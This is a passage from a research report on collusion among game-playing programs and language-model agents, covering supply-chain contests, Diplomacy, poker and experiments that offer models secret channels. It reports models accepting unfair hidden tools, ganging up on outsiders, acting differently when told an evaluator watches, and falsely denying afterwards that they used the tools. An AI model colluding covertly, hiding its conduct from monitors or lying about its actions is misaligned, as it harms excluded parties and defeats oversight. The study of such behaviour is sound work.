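The ban on discussion also left room for one-sided arrangements. The organiser published the entrants' code and descriptions of their methods, so a team could build a program to pair quickly with a known rival without speaking to its designers.

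### The Supply Chain Management League

The Supply Chain Management League (SCML) has been part of an international competition for negotiating agents since 2019. Each agent manages a factory in a simulated supply chain. It buys materials from factories at the previous level, turns them into products and sells those to factories at the next level. The agents negotiate prices, quantities and delivery dates in private, and the agent with the highest average profit wins. A deal can profit both sides, so the game is not constant-sum.

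*Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the contest. Each simulation includes at most one copy of a team's program in the standard track and two to four in the collusion track. The collusion track's rules call it "perfectly legal" for these copies to try to corner the market together. According to the league's documentation (SCML), the organisers encourage such collusion and do not regard it as cheating.

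Both tracks already existed in 2020, according to *Agent Merchant*, a participant's account of that year's league. In 2021 the organisers added OneShot, a simpler game that also allows only one copy of a program per team. This limit prevents a program from colluding with copies of itself, but two teams' programs could still coordinate, as programs from unrelated teams did in the Lemonade Stand Game.

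The collusion track tests a designer's ability to exploit several places in a market, not partner choice. A copy's partners come from the same designer, who can give them all the same plan, so the track is closer to what Southampton did in 2004.

In 2020 the organisers scored a team's factories separately and used the median, which let a team raise its score by moving money between them. Suppose three factories earn 10 each, for a median of 10. If one of them instead loses 20 through bad deals with the other two, which then earn 25 each, the total is still 30 but the median rises to 25. SCML (2021) called this "median-pumping" and stopped it by adding up the money and stock of all of a team's factories before calculating profit. A team could then gain only by earning more from the rest of the market or wasting less.

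### Results in the two tracks

Only a few programs have published results in both tracks, or entered both.

| Year | Program | Standard track | Collusion track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | M4 | First, 167 | First, 383 |
| 2021 | Charlies Agent | Second, 3 | Second, 87 |
| 2022 | M5 | Second, −155 | No published result |
| 2022 | CharliesAgent | Outside the top three | No published result |
| 2023 | M5 | Not a finalist | 29, without a rank |

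*Published scores of programs entered for both tracks.*

In 2021 the same two programs came first and second in both tracks. This is weak evidence that skill at trading and skill at colluding go together. Two programs would keep the same order half the time by chance, and the collusion score that year also rewarded ordinary trading, so a program could win the track without colluding well. The rise from 167 to 383 also does not measure what M4 gained from collusion, because its rivals also had several copies in the second track.

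SCML (2022) therefore changed the score to a difference. For each set-up, the organisers run one simulation in which a program controls M factories. They then run M more, in each of which it controls one of those factories and programs from outside the contest control the rest. The score is

D = S<sub>together</sub> − (S<sub>1</sub> + … + S<sub>M</sub>)/M,

where S<sub>together</sub> is the program's profit rate with all M factories and S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>M</sub> are its profit rates with one. A program that earns 50 per cent either way scores 0, while one that earns 10 per cent alone and 30 per cent with its copies scores 20 points. The better trader can thus lose the track, as the organisers intended, because they wanted to separate the quality of the collusion from the quality of the trading.

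A weakness of the new score is that a program can raise D by trading badly in the simulations where it is alone. The rules therefore treat deliberately poor play in those simulations as cheating, but to enforce this rule, an organiser has to tell deliberate failure from incompetence.

The comparison also replaces the copies with companions that may negotiate better or worse, so part of D can come from the quality of the companions rather than from coordination. Zeng and Rudzicz avoid this problem in their card game by keeping the same models and removing only their secret tool.

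D also leaves out the effect on a third system. In 2022 the three copies ran factories at the same level of the chain. If they held out for higher prices, they could lower the score of a buyer at the next level, who would pay more, and raise the score of a rival seller at their own level, who could also charge more. Measuring this effect would require comparing the outsiders' profits with and without the copies. The organisers' simulations made that comparison possible, but their scoring did not use it.

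### Why the collusion track ended

There are almost no public results for the new score. Two of the 22 official participants in 2022 entered the collusion track, and the final results name winners only for the other two tracks. SCML (2023) lists only one program under collusion, M5, with a score of 29. If that score followed the new rule, M5 earned more with its copies than alone. There was no other collusion score that year to compare it with, and AgentSDH's winning score of 173 in the standard track was on a different scale.

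SCML (2024) announced that the collusion track would not run that year, and the documentation now lists it as discontinued. Neither gives a reason or mentions any complaint that collusion had been unfair to other entrants. Low entry is a plausible reason. The organisers also rebuilt the standard track in 2024 as an extension of the simpler OneShot game, so keeping the collusion track would have meant maintaining the older simulation for one or two teams. The rebuilt standard track had nine listed programs, compared with four that qualified for the old game in 2023. This suggests that the old game's complexity had discouraged entrants, although some teams in 2024 entered their OneShot programs in both tracks.

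## How the choice of opponents changes a score: tests against copies of one system

The collusion track compared a program's profits when it played with its own copies to its profits when it played with unrelated programs. Examiners have also seated one system against several copies of another and scored the outsider. A low score in such a test may mean that the outsider plays badly, or that the copies share habits unfamiliar to the outsider.

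### Ability as an average over companions

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make the other players part of the definition of the ability. They define an agent's social intelligence as its expected performance over a set of environments, such as games, in the company of a given set of other agents. For a tested system C, the formula is

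Υ(C) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> w<sub>M</sub>(μ) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>S</sub>(i, μ) Σ<sub>l</sub> w<sub>L</sub>(l) R<sub>i</sub>(μ, l, C).

Here μ is an environment, i is a seat in it, and l is a line-up with seat i left empty. R<sub>i</sub>(μ, l, C) is C's average reward when it takes that seat. The three weights set how much each environment, seat and line-up counts.

In the naming game with talk, C averaged 30 with ordinary companions and 15 with very persuasive ones. If the ordinary line-up counts for 3/4 of the overall score, C scores 26.25. If the two line-ups count equally, it scores 22.5. An overall score therefore can't be interpreted until the examiner states which companions it covers and how much each counts.

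An examiner who wants socially able companions for a test faces a circular problem, because the examiner must identify them before the test exists. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier proposal to build the set of companions in stages, with each stage giving more weight to the agents that performed best in the previous one. This procedure could fill a test with colluders, because an alliance that raises its members' scores at one stage also makes them more common at the next.

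The definition judges social intelligence by results, so an agent that is generous and open but scores poorly does not count as socially intelligent. Forming and breaking alliances is part of the ability, so a system that negotiates a partnership during play deserves the points it gains. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) distinguishes such alliances from teams. Members of a team always receive identical rewards, and the agents cannot change who belongs to it. An alliance forms through the agents' behaviour, so it does not appear in the description of the game.

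### What a good test needs

The 2014 paper also proposes properties for judging whether a game and a set of companions make a good test. An examiner can estimate several of these properties numerically from results.

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Action dependency | How much the tested system's moves change with its companions |
| Reward dependency | How much its score changes with its companions |
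| Slot reward dependency | Whether the rewards in two seats rise together (up to +1) or in opposition (down to −1) |
| Discrimination | How much the scores of different tested systems differ |
| Grading | How often three systems can be put in order, without A beating B, B beating C and C beating A |
| Anticipation | How much a system gains from companions whose behaviour it can predict, compared with random ones |

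*Measurable properties of a test, after Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo.*

Rewards should also have upper and lower limits, and seats should ideally be interchangeable. A valid test covers all of the intended ability and nothing else. A reliable test gives a score close to the true value of Υ, and an efficient one does so quickly.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure unreliability as the average squared error, which is the sum of the variance and the squared bias. Playing more games reduces the variance, but it does not remove the bias that arises when a colluding pair appears in the sampled line-ups more often than its weight warrants.

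Capable agents make a test easier as teammates and harder as opponents. Coordination differs from ordinary difficulty because it can keep a test from distinguishing better systems from worse ones. In the naming game, very persuasive companions widened the better system's lead over C from 6 points to 7.5, while companions that always named each other reduced it to zero.

Slot reward dependency can also help reveal an alliance. It is defined as a correlation between average rewards across line-ups, but an examiner can calculate the same correlation across the rounds of one game. In the odd-one-out game with three independent coins, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is −1/2. If A and B share a secret coin, they always receive the same payoff, so their correlation is +1.

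### How far random line-ups dilute an alliance

To simplify the formula, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo assume that the weight of a line-up is the product of its members' individual weights. This is the same as drawing each companion independently from a pool, with repeats allowed.

Suppose the pool for the naming game holds ten equally weighted systems, including A, B and C. Each system averages 30 points, except in line-ups that include both A and B, who always name each other. When C is the tested system, both are its companions in 2 per cent of line-ups. C scores nothing in those, which lowers its overall score by 0.6 points. When A is the tested system, its companions are B and one of the eight other systems in 16 per cent of line-ups, and A scores 45 points in those. This raises A's overall score by 2.4 points, ignoring the few line-ups that contain A or B twice.

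Random line-ups therefore protect C's score fairly well but not its rank. A now leads an equally able C by 3 points, mostly because of A's gain. An examiner who assumes independent weights cannot correct for this by giving less weight to line-ups that contain both A and B, because that requires setting the weights line-up by line-up, as the general formula allows.

Copies matter less in this scheme if all systems cooperate equally well with their own copies. Suppose each of the ten systems names only its own copy whenever exactly one is present. C then faces two copies of another system in 9 per cent of line-ups, which lowers its overall score by 2.7 points. It is joined by exactly one copy of itself in 18 per cent, which raises its overall score by 2.7 points. The two effects cancel unless an examiner counts only the line-ups in which C faces copies of another system.

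### Measuring what two opponents do together

An examiner who suspects A and B can replace them one at a time. Let s(A,B) be C's average score when A and B fill the other two seats, and let R be a reference opponent, a fixed and known system. The pair's joint effect on C is

J = s(A,B) − s(A,R) − s(R,B) + s(R,R).

Suppose C averages 33 against two copies of R, 28 against A and R, 27 against R and B, and 10 against A and B. Replacing one copy of R with A costs C 5 points, and replacing the other with B costs it 6. If these effects simply added up, C would average 22 against A and B together. It averages 10, so

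J = 10 − 28 − 27 + 33 = −12.

C loses 23 points between the easiest line-up and the hardest. Of these, 11 come from what A and B do separately and 12 from their combination. If the effects of A and B simply added up, J would be zero, however strong A and B were.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's measure of cooperative anticipation resembles J, but it is calculated from the partners' rewards. It adds A's and B's rewards when they play together, then subtracts what each earns when a random agent replaces the other. They apply it both to teammates and to agents from different teams that cooperate against a third. The partners can gain without C losing. For example, if two sellers hold out for higher prices, a rival seller may profit too, and then J is positive.

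A negative J does not prove intent. In the odd-one-out game, J is −1 if A and B share a secret coin and R tosses its own. It is also −1 if C tosses a coin and A and B both always pick 0, even if neither has any information about the other.

J also does not always capture the whole harm. Suppose A and B in the naming game name at random until they recognise each other. J is then −30, which is all that C loses. If A instead always names whoever sits in B's seat, and B always names whoever sits in A's, C still gets nothing against A and B, but J is only −7.5. This is because each habit alone already lowers C's average to 18.75, whether C plays against A and R or against R and B.

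The effects of honest opponents need not add up exactly either. Suppose players race for 100 points, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. C and R have strength 1, and A and B have strength 2. C averages 33.3 against two copies of R, 25 against one copy of R and either A or B, and 20 against A and B together. J is about +3.3 without any coordination, which would hide a small alliance. An examiner should therefore calculate J for pairs known to be independent before deciding what value is suspicious.

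The reference opponents can cause a false alarm. If two copies of R coordinate, they lower the baseline score, s(R,R). Suppose A and B are honest and C averages 22 against them, but two copies of R hold C to 25 instead of 33. J is then 22 − 28 − 27 + 25 = −8, and A and B wrongly appear to be colluding. Using two unrelated reference systems, one for each seat, reduces this risk.

Estimating J accurately also takes many games. If the four averages are independent and have the same standard error, the standard error of J is twice as large. A J of −12 is therefore at least two standard errors from zero only if each average has a standard error of at most 3 points. A leaderboard of 21 systems has 210 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about ten would look unusual by chance.

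### Diplomacy and the one-against-six test

Some of the best evidence about tests against copies of one system comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Researchers at Facebook AI Research, later Meta AI, built a series of programs to play it between 2020 and 2022. The field has since moved on to language models, but these programs still show clearly how the choice of opponents affects a score.

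The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can attack, hold its position, or support another unit, including another player's. The programs played the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages, so they could cooperate only through their orders.

If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. The scoring also allows kingmaking. Suppose C holds 14 centres and A and B hold 10 each. C's score is 49.5 per cent. If B lets A take seven of its centres, C still has 14 but its score falls to 39.7 per cent. If B gives up an eighth centre, A wins outright and C gets nothing.

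*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program called SearchBot. It starts from a blueprint, a neural network trained to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. On each turn it takes the most likely orders for every player, estimates an equilibrium among them, and plays its own orders from that equilibrium.

Following earlier work, Gray and colleagues compared programs by playing one agent against six copies of another. If all seven are equally good, the lone agent should average a score of 1/7, or about 14.3 per cent. SearchBot averaged 51.1 per cent against six copies of DipNet, an earlier program trained on human games, while DipNet averaged 0.7 per cent against six copies of SearchBot. In this case, both results indicate that SearchBot is stronger.

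Two human players, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, also played alone against six copies of one program, in 35 games against each program. Their average score was 39.1 per cent against DipNet, 22.5 per cent against the blueprint without search, and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, so they had already practised the format against the weaker programs.

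Gray and colleagues used these games to test whether an expert could find and exploit a weakness in SearchBot, and the two experts found none. The games are weaker evidence of whether SearchBot plays better than the experts, because six copies of it may also be well suited to playing with each other. Better evidence of its skill comes from 116 games on a public website, where SearchBot played anonymously among humans and averaged 26.6 per cent.

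All the copies relied on the same blueprint, which gave them a common basis for coordination. Gray and colleagues checked whether separate runs of the search, each estimating its own equilibrium, produced compatible strategies. In 28 simulated games with one search agent and six copies of DipNet, averaging the strategies from two runs gave a result about as close to equilibrium as either run alone. Copies of SearchBot could therefore choose compatible orders without communicating during the game.

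An outsider that has learned how the six copies play can still do very well against them. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to exploit a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot, and it averaged at least 42 per cent. A low score is therefore not necessarily the most that a newcomer could achieve.

### When both outsiders lose

SearchBot and DipNet both learned from human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. DORA began with random networks and learned by playing against itself.

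In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78 per cent after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, its results depended heavily on which players it faced.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score | Score with the roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
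| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

*Average scores from Bakhtin and colleagues; equal players would average 14.3 per cent.*

The human-initialised agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved through a similar method of self-play. Its tests against SearchBot show the same agent to be stronger in both directions, as do DORA's tests against DipNet.

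The last three rows of the table differ: each agent scores below an equal share, 14.3 per cent, when it is the outsider. If only strength mattered, the stronger agent would have scored at least an equal share when it played alone. DORA's 11.0 per cent against six SearchBots is only about two standard errors below an equal share, so that match-up is weak evidence by itself.

The two DORA runs are much more convincing. They used the same method and differed only in the random numbers that started their training, yet each scored far below an equal share when it played alone against six copies of the other. The outsider got 7.5 or 3.2 per cent, while each copy averaged about 15 or 16 per cent. Because the scores add up to 100 per cent, the six copies divide the outsider's loss among themselves, so each gains little.

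Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the result to incompatible equilibria. Two players may both benefit from attacking a third, but they have to agree on where to attack, which unit should move and which should support it. An order to support an attack is useless unless it matches the attack exactly. Different groups can settle on different arrangements, and it is in each player's interest to follow the one its group uses. A newcomer that follows a different convention gives support that nobody needs and receives none.

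This is tacit coordination, as this report uses the term. The copies exchanged no messages or handshake signals, and each was trained to raise its own score. The convention works only because the other copies follow it too.

The scores do not show how much of the outsider's loss comes from this coordination. An agent trained against its own copies may also predict strangers badly and blunder in unfamiliar positions, even if its opponents don't coordinate. To separate the two explanations, an examiner could measure J by holding five seats fixed and replacing the other two copies, one at a time, with unrelated reference programs. The results would show whether the two copies hurt the outsider more together than separately.

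The choice of copies can even reverse a ranking. In these experiments, SearchBot averaged 49.4 per cent against six copies of DipNet, while DORA averaged 22.8 per cent. Against six copies of the human-initialised agent, DORA averaged 2.2 per cent and SearchBot only 0.5 per cent. Neither program had changed, so a claim that one is better at Diplomacy has to specify the opponents.

### DORA in mixed company

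*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later tested a retrained DORA against more varied opponents. The paper mainly introduced Diplodocus, an agent that also learned through self-play but was penalized for straying too far from human play.

They first filled the seats at random from a population of programs, which is close to the independent line-ups in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's simplified formula. DORA averaged 13 per cent, now clearly above SearchBot's 7 per cent, and the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 per cent. These scores still depend on the population, and adding more agents that share DORA's conventions would probably have raised DORA's score.

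The researchers then organised a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. Four agents played 50 games each. DORA averaged 13 per cent, with a standard error of 3, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. One version of Diplodocus averaged 26 per cent and ranked third, and the other averaged 27 per cent and ranked first.

DORA's score among humans was close to an equal share, and well above what either earlier DORA run scored against six copies of the other. The comparison is rough, because the 2022 version was a new training run and the games had different time limits. But it suggests that a group of copies with a fixed convention can be harder for an outsider to play against than a group of people who do not all play alike.

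The tournament also took precautions against collusion among the humans. All players were anonymous, and they knew that each game included an AI agent, but nobody told them which player it was. This made it hard for six people to unite against the program. The organisers paid players by the hour instead of by result to reduce the risk of cheating by collusion. Hourly pay removes the financial motive for a secret deal, but also for playing well. Neither measure prevents two players from cooperating through their orders, which is a normal part of Diplomacy.

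### Pluribus and five copies at a poker table

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) had already used copies as opponents for people. Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em and learned its basic strategy by playing against itself. In one experiment, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.

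Brown and Sandholm argued that the five copies of Pluribus could not intentionally collude against the human, because Pluribus does not know who its opponents are and does not adapt its play to them. These conditions rule out a handshake like Southampton's, since a program that treats every opponent alike cannot give chips only to its allies. If each copy also drew its own random numbers, the copies had no shared randomness hidden from the human.

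The conditions do not rule out tacit coordination, which does not require a program to recognise its opponents. The copies learned by playing against the same strategy, so their betting habits may fit together better than they fit those of an unfamiliar program. This can matter in principle, since a player in three-player Kuhn poker can lose when the three strategies come from different equilibria.

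The reverse experiment suggests that shared habits were not the main reason for the result. One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Pluribus therefore won both as the outsider and as the majority, whereas each DORA run did badly as the outsider. Poker also gives two players fewer chances to help each other than Diplomacy, where an attack often needs a second player's support. The two experiments involved different groups of professionals and the margins of error are wide, so shared habits could still have made a small contribution.

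More recent tests also use a fixed set of players. In 2026, *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* placed pairs of language models in games with simpler algorithms. An examiner would have to replace the models one at a time to find out whether the two in a pair also coordinated against the algorithms.

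## Experiments that offer language models a chance to collude

In the Diplomacy and poker experiments, copies of a program could coordinate only through their moves and shared habits. Other researchers give two language models a private channel or shared advice, then compare all players' scores with and without it. They know who the allies are and when the alliance began, which is hard to establish in an open contest. But a model may take the offer as a sign that it is supposed to collude.

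### Which models accept a secret tool

Zeng and Rudzicz used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, each round has a target card. Players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming that they all match it. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers, so the risk of elimination rises from one in six on the first pull to certainty on the sixth.

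In Cleanup, players move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing if the nearby river becomes too polluted, but cleaning the river earns no points. A player can also zap a neighbour to freeze it for five steps.

The researchers offered the models two tools. A secret channel lets two players exchange private messages, and a secret hint gives both of them advice that the other players do not see. In Liar's Bar, the advice is to challenge the other players instead of each other. A model that accepts a tool names a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also accepts. Either can refuse without penalty.

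The standard offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. A neutral version describes private, exclusive access but omits the language about unfairness and fighting the others. A third version raises ethical concerns about using the tool. Twelve models received all three versions, and four newer ones received the first two.

| Model | Standard offer | Neutral offer | Offer with ethical concerns |
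|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 83 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, LLaMA-3-70B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 |
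| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 68 | 100 / 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 / 28 | 100 / 100 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 56 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | – |

*Percentage of offers accepted in Liar's Bar, for the channel and then the hint.*

The tools are the same in every column, so the comparison isolates the effect of the description. Ten of the first twelve models accepted nearly every offer when the tool was described as unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused those offers but often accepted the same tools when the wording was neutral. An examiner therefore cannot conclude from one refusal that a model would refuse to collude.

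Acceptance is also ambiguous. The standard offer presents the tool as the game designer's choice, so a model could reasonably treat it as part of a game about deception. When the researchers removed the reference to the designer, most models that had accepted still did, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's to zero. The instruction to maximise points and survival also affected acceptance. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14 per cent of the time but still always accepted the channel, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hint 24 per cent of the time and the channel 68 per cent.

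Some refusals had little to do with fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused two tools that the offer described as fair and available to everyone, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted both. In the tests of newer models, some prompts added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, and others that it could not. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of the unfair hint fell from 68 to 36 per cent when the evaluator could inspect the decision and stayed at 68 per cent when it could not. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, whether or not the evaluator could see the decision. An examiner who tells models they are being monitored may therefore observe less collusion than would otherwise occur.

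Collusion also requires a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer, but it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation. Only 30 per cent of GPT-4.1's channel offers and 3 per cent of its hint offers led to a working alliance. A model that refuses can therefore protect a third system in the same line-up, at least when the others prefer the refusing model as a partner.

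### What the players left out lost

Zeng and Rudzicz then measured how the tools affected play, using four small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each condition three times. A run of Liar's Bar had 50 games, with the tool introduced at game 20. A run of Cleanup had 20 games, with the channel introduced at game 5 or the hint at game 10. In comparison runs, the same models played without any tool.

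| Game and tool | Allied pair | Players left out | The same two players in runs without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 | 3.90 → 3.89 |
| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 | 3.90 → 3.89 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 | 5.33 → 5.84 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 | 5.76 → 6.30 |

*Mean score per game before and after the tool came into use. The last column splits the comparison runs at the same game.*

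In Cleanup, the players outside the pair lost 94 per cent of their score after the pair received the channel and 99 per cent after the pair received the hint. Nothing similar happened in the comparison runs. The pair zapped about as often as before, which suggests that they stopped zapping each other and aimed at the outsiders instead, though the rates alone do not show whom they hit. The outsiders almost stopped collecting apples, cleaning and zapping.

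With the channel, the allies' own score fell slightly, and the combined harvest of all four players dropped by half. An examiner who looked only for unusually high scores would have missed the alliance.

In Liar's Bar, by contrast, the allies' score tripled with the channel, but the other two players' scores hardly changed. Those two averaged 2.99 before the channel existed and 3.06 after it came into use. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that they were harmed, because they averaged 3.89 in the comparison runs, but their scores were already low before the channel existed, so the alliance cannot have caused the gap. The game is not constant-sum, so a pair can gain without taking anything from the others.

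Neither game clearly meets every condition for weak collusion, because the average scores do not show both a gain for the pair and a loss for the outsiders in the same game. The pair gained in Liar's Bar, and the outsiders lost in Cleanup. The paper's stronger evidence that the pair gained in Cleanup is that their cumulative score was higher than in the comparison runs.

A player whose score does not change can still fall in the ranking, as in the Connect-4 contest. Zeng and Rudzicz measure how evenly the players shared the rewards. Their index is 1 if all four players score the same and 0.5 if two of them split everything equally. The channel lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup.

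In Liar's Bar, the allies challenged 98 per cent of the time before they had a private channel and 31 per cent of the time afterwards. Their messages explain part of this drop. The sender revealed its cards in about 80 per cent of the 1,869 private messages and promised not to challenge its partner in 74 per cent. The prompt did not ask for these promises, so the models came up with them on their own. The hint, in contrast, told the partners not to challenge each other, so the results with the hint mainly show what happens when models follow collusive advice.

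Some of the pair's gain may come from challenging less often rather than from coordination. A player earns 2 points for challenging a bluff, loses 1 for challenging an honest play if it survives, and earns 2 for letting an honest play pass. If the previous player bluffs with probability b, challenging earns an average of 3b − 1 and passing earns 2(1 − b), leaving eliminations aside, so challenging is better only if b is above 0.6. The future allies bluffed about 44 per cent of the time and the others about 60 per cent, so a player that challenged almost everything could probably have done better by challenging less, even without an ally. To separate the two effects, an examiner could run the same models with advice to challenge less but no alliance.

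The gameplay results come from only three runs per condition. The significance tests, which the paper calls exploratory, treat games within a run as independent even though the players remember earlier games. The collapse in Cleanup is too large for these weaknesses to matter much, but it occurred with small models. The researchers tested newer models only on whether they accept the tools and later admit it.

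### Regret and coalition advantage

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in tasks where all the agents are supposed to work together. In one, software engineers divide up tickets describing pieces of work. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents arrange meetings. The agents discuss a plan in several rounds of messages, then each chooses its actions.

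In these tasks, two agents collude if they pursue a goal of their own at the expense of the common one. Regret, the difference between the best possible result and the actual one, measures the harm. Overall regret is the highest total reward the team could have earned minus the total it earned. An individual agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the pair minus the average regret of the pair.

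Suppose agents A and B form a pair, C and D are outside it, and the best possible total is 33.

| Agent | Reward | Best reward from changing only its own choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 2 |

*An invented example.*

The team earned 28, so its overall regret is 5. The pair's average regret is 0.5 and the average for C and D is 3, which gives a coalition advantage of 2.5. The pair came closer to its best available choices than they did.

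Coalition advantage can fail to capture the harm that matters most to a third system, because individual regret takes the other agents' choices as fixed. Suppose A and B privately agree to reserve the two best tickets, and C, which would otherwise have taken one worth 9, takes one worth 5. If every better ticket is taken and claiming a taken ticket would earn C less than 5, C's regret is zero even though the alliance reduced its reward by 4 points. To measure C's loss, an examiner should also compare C's reward with what it earns when A and B do not coordinate.

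### Adding a private channel

To test whether agents collude without being asked to, Nakamura and colleagues picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel in addition to the public one. The prompt did not hint at collusion and presented both channels the same way. They tested 19 models, using copies of a single model for all the agents in a team, and ran each set-up ten times with and without the private channel. Another language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

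The private channel raised the rating by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not establish that the pair gained anything. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as would be expected by chance.

When the researchers instead told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward, coalition advantage increased for 15 models. This condition tests whether models can collude when instructed to, not whether they would do so unprompted.

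GPT-4.1 mini may have gained from the channel without any instruction. Over 50 runs, its coalition advantage increased by an average of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large increase in the first experiment, so they describe the result as exploratory. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having a second channel, since two agents that can talk more may plan better. A public channel of the same capacity would be a useful comparison.

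### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for when agents plan in their messages to collude but then mostly act non-collusively. One reason is that colluding takes skill. In the ticket task, allied copies of Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose first, because they overlooked better tickets still available. Some pairs tried to persuade the others by claiming authority or offering favours, but both partners went for the same ticket and did worse than pairs that did not try persuasion.

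Colluding agents also need enough power to affect the result. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent distributing supplies usually achieved their aims, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they had few useful actions. A suspicious conversation between two agents with little influence may therefore have no effect on a third system's score.

The ratings are uncertain, partly because the simplest version of the scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Some of the half-point increase may therefore reflect ordinary planning in private. When three people rated 36 of the conversations, the language model's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on this version, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlations were only 0.37 and 0.42 on two more detailed versions, but the people also agreed less with each other on those.

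Messages can make an alliance look more harmful than it was, or fail to reveal one. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, the agents almost never put their coordination into words. Across the 19 models in *COLOSSEUM*, the change in the collusion rating did not correlate significantly with the change in coalition advantage. In Liar's Bar, however, a large change in play accompanied the promises not to challenge. An examiner can learn from messages how a pair coordinates, but has to measure the effect on a third system from actions and scores.

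Asking the models is also unreliable. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool after the record showed that they had. Three of the four models sometimes denied it. There were 72 denials in 456 replies about the secret tools, and in 65 of those cases the model kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the prompt said that the observer could see only the model's public report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that situation, but it also usually denied accepting fair tools, so a false denial does not prove that a model was hiding something unfair.

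Private messages are still worth monitoring. In another experiment with agents told to collude, Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and announce on the public channel any coordination it found. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This is good evidence that privacy helped the colluding pairs, though the monitor looked for any private agreement about tasks and would also have exposed harmless agreements.

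### Auctions with an optional chat

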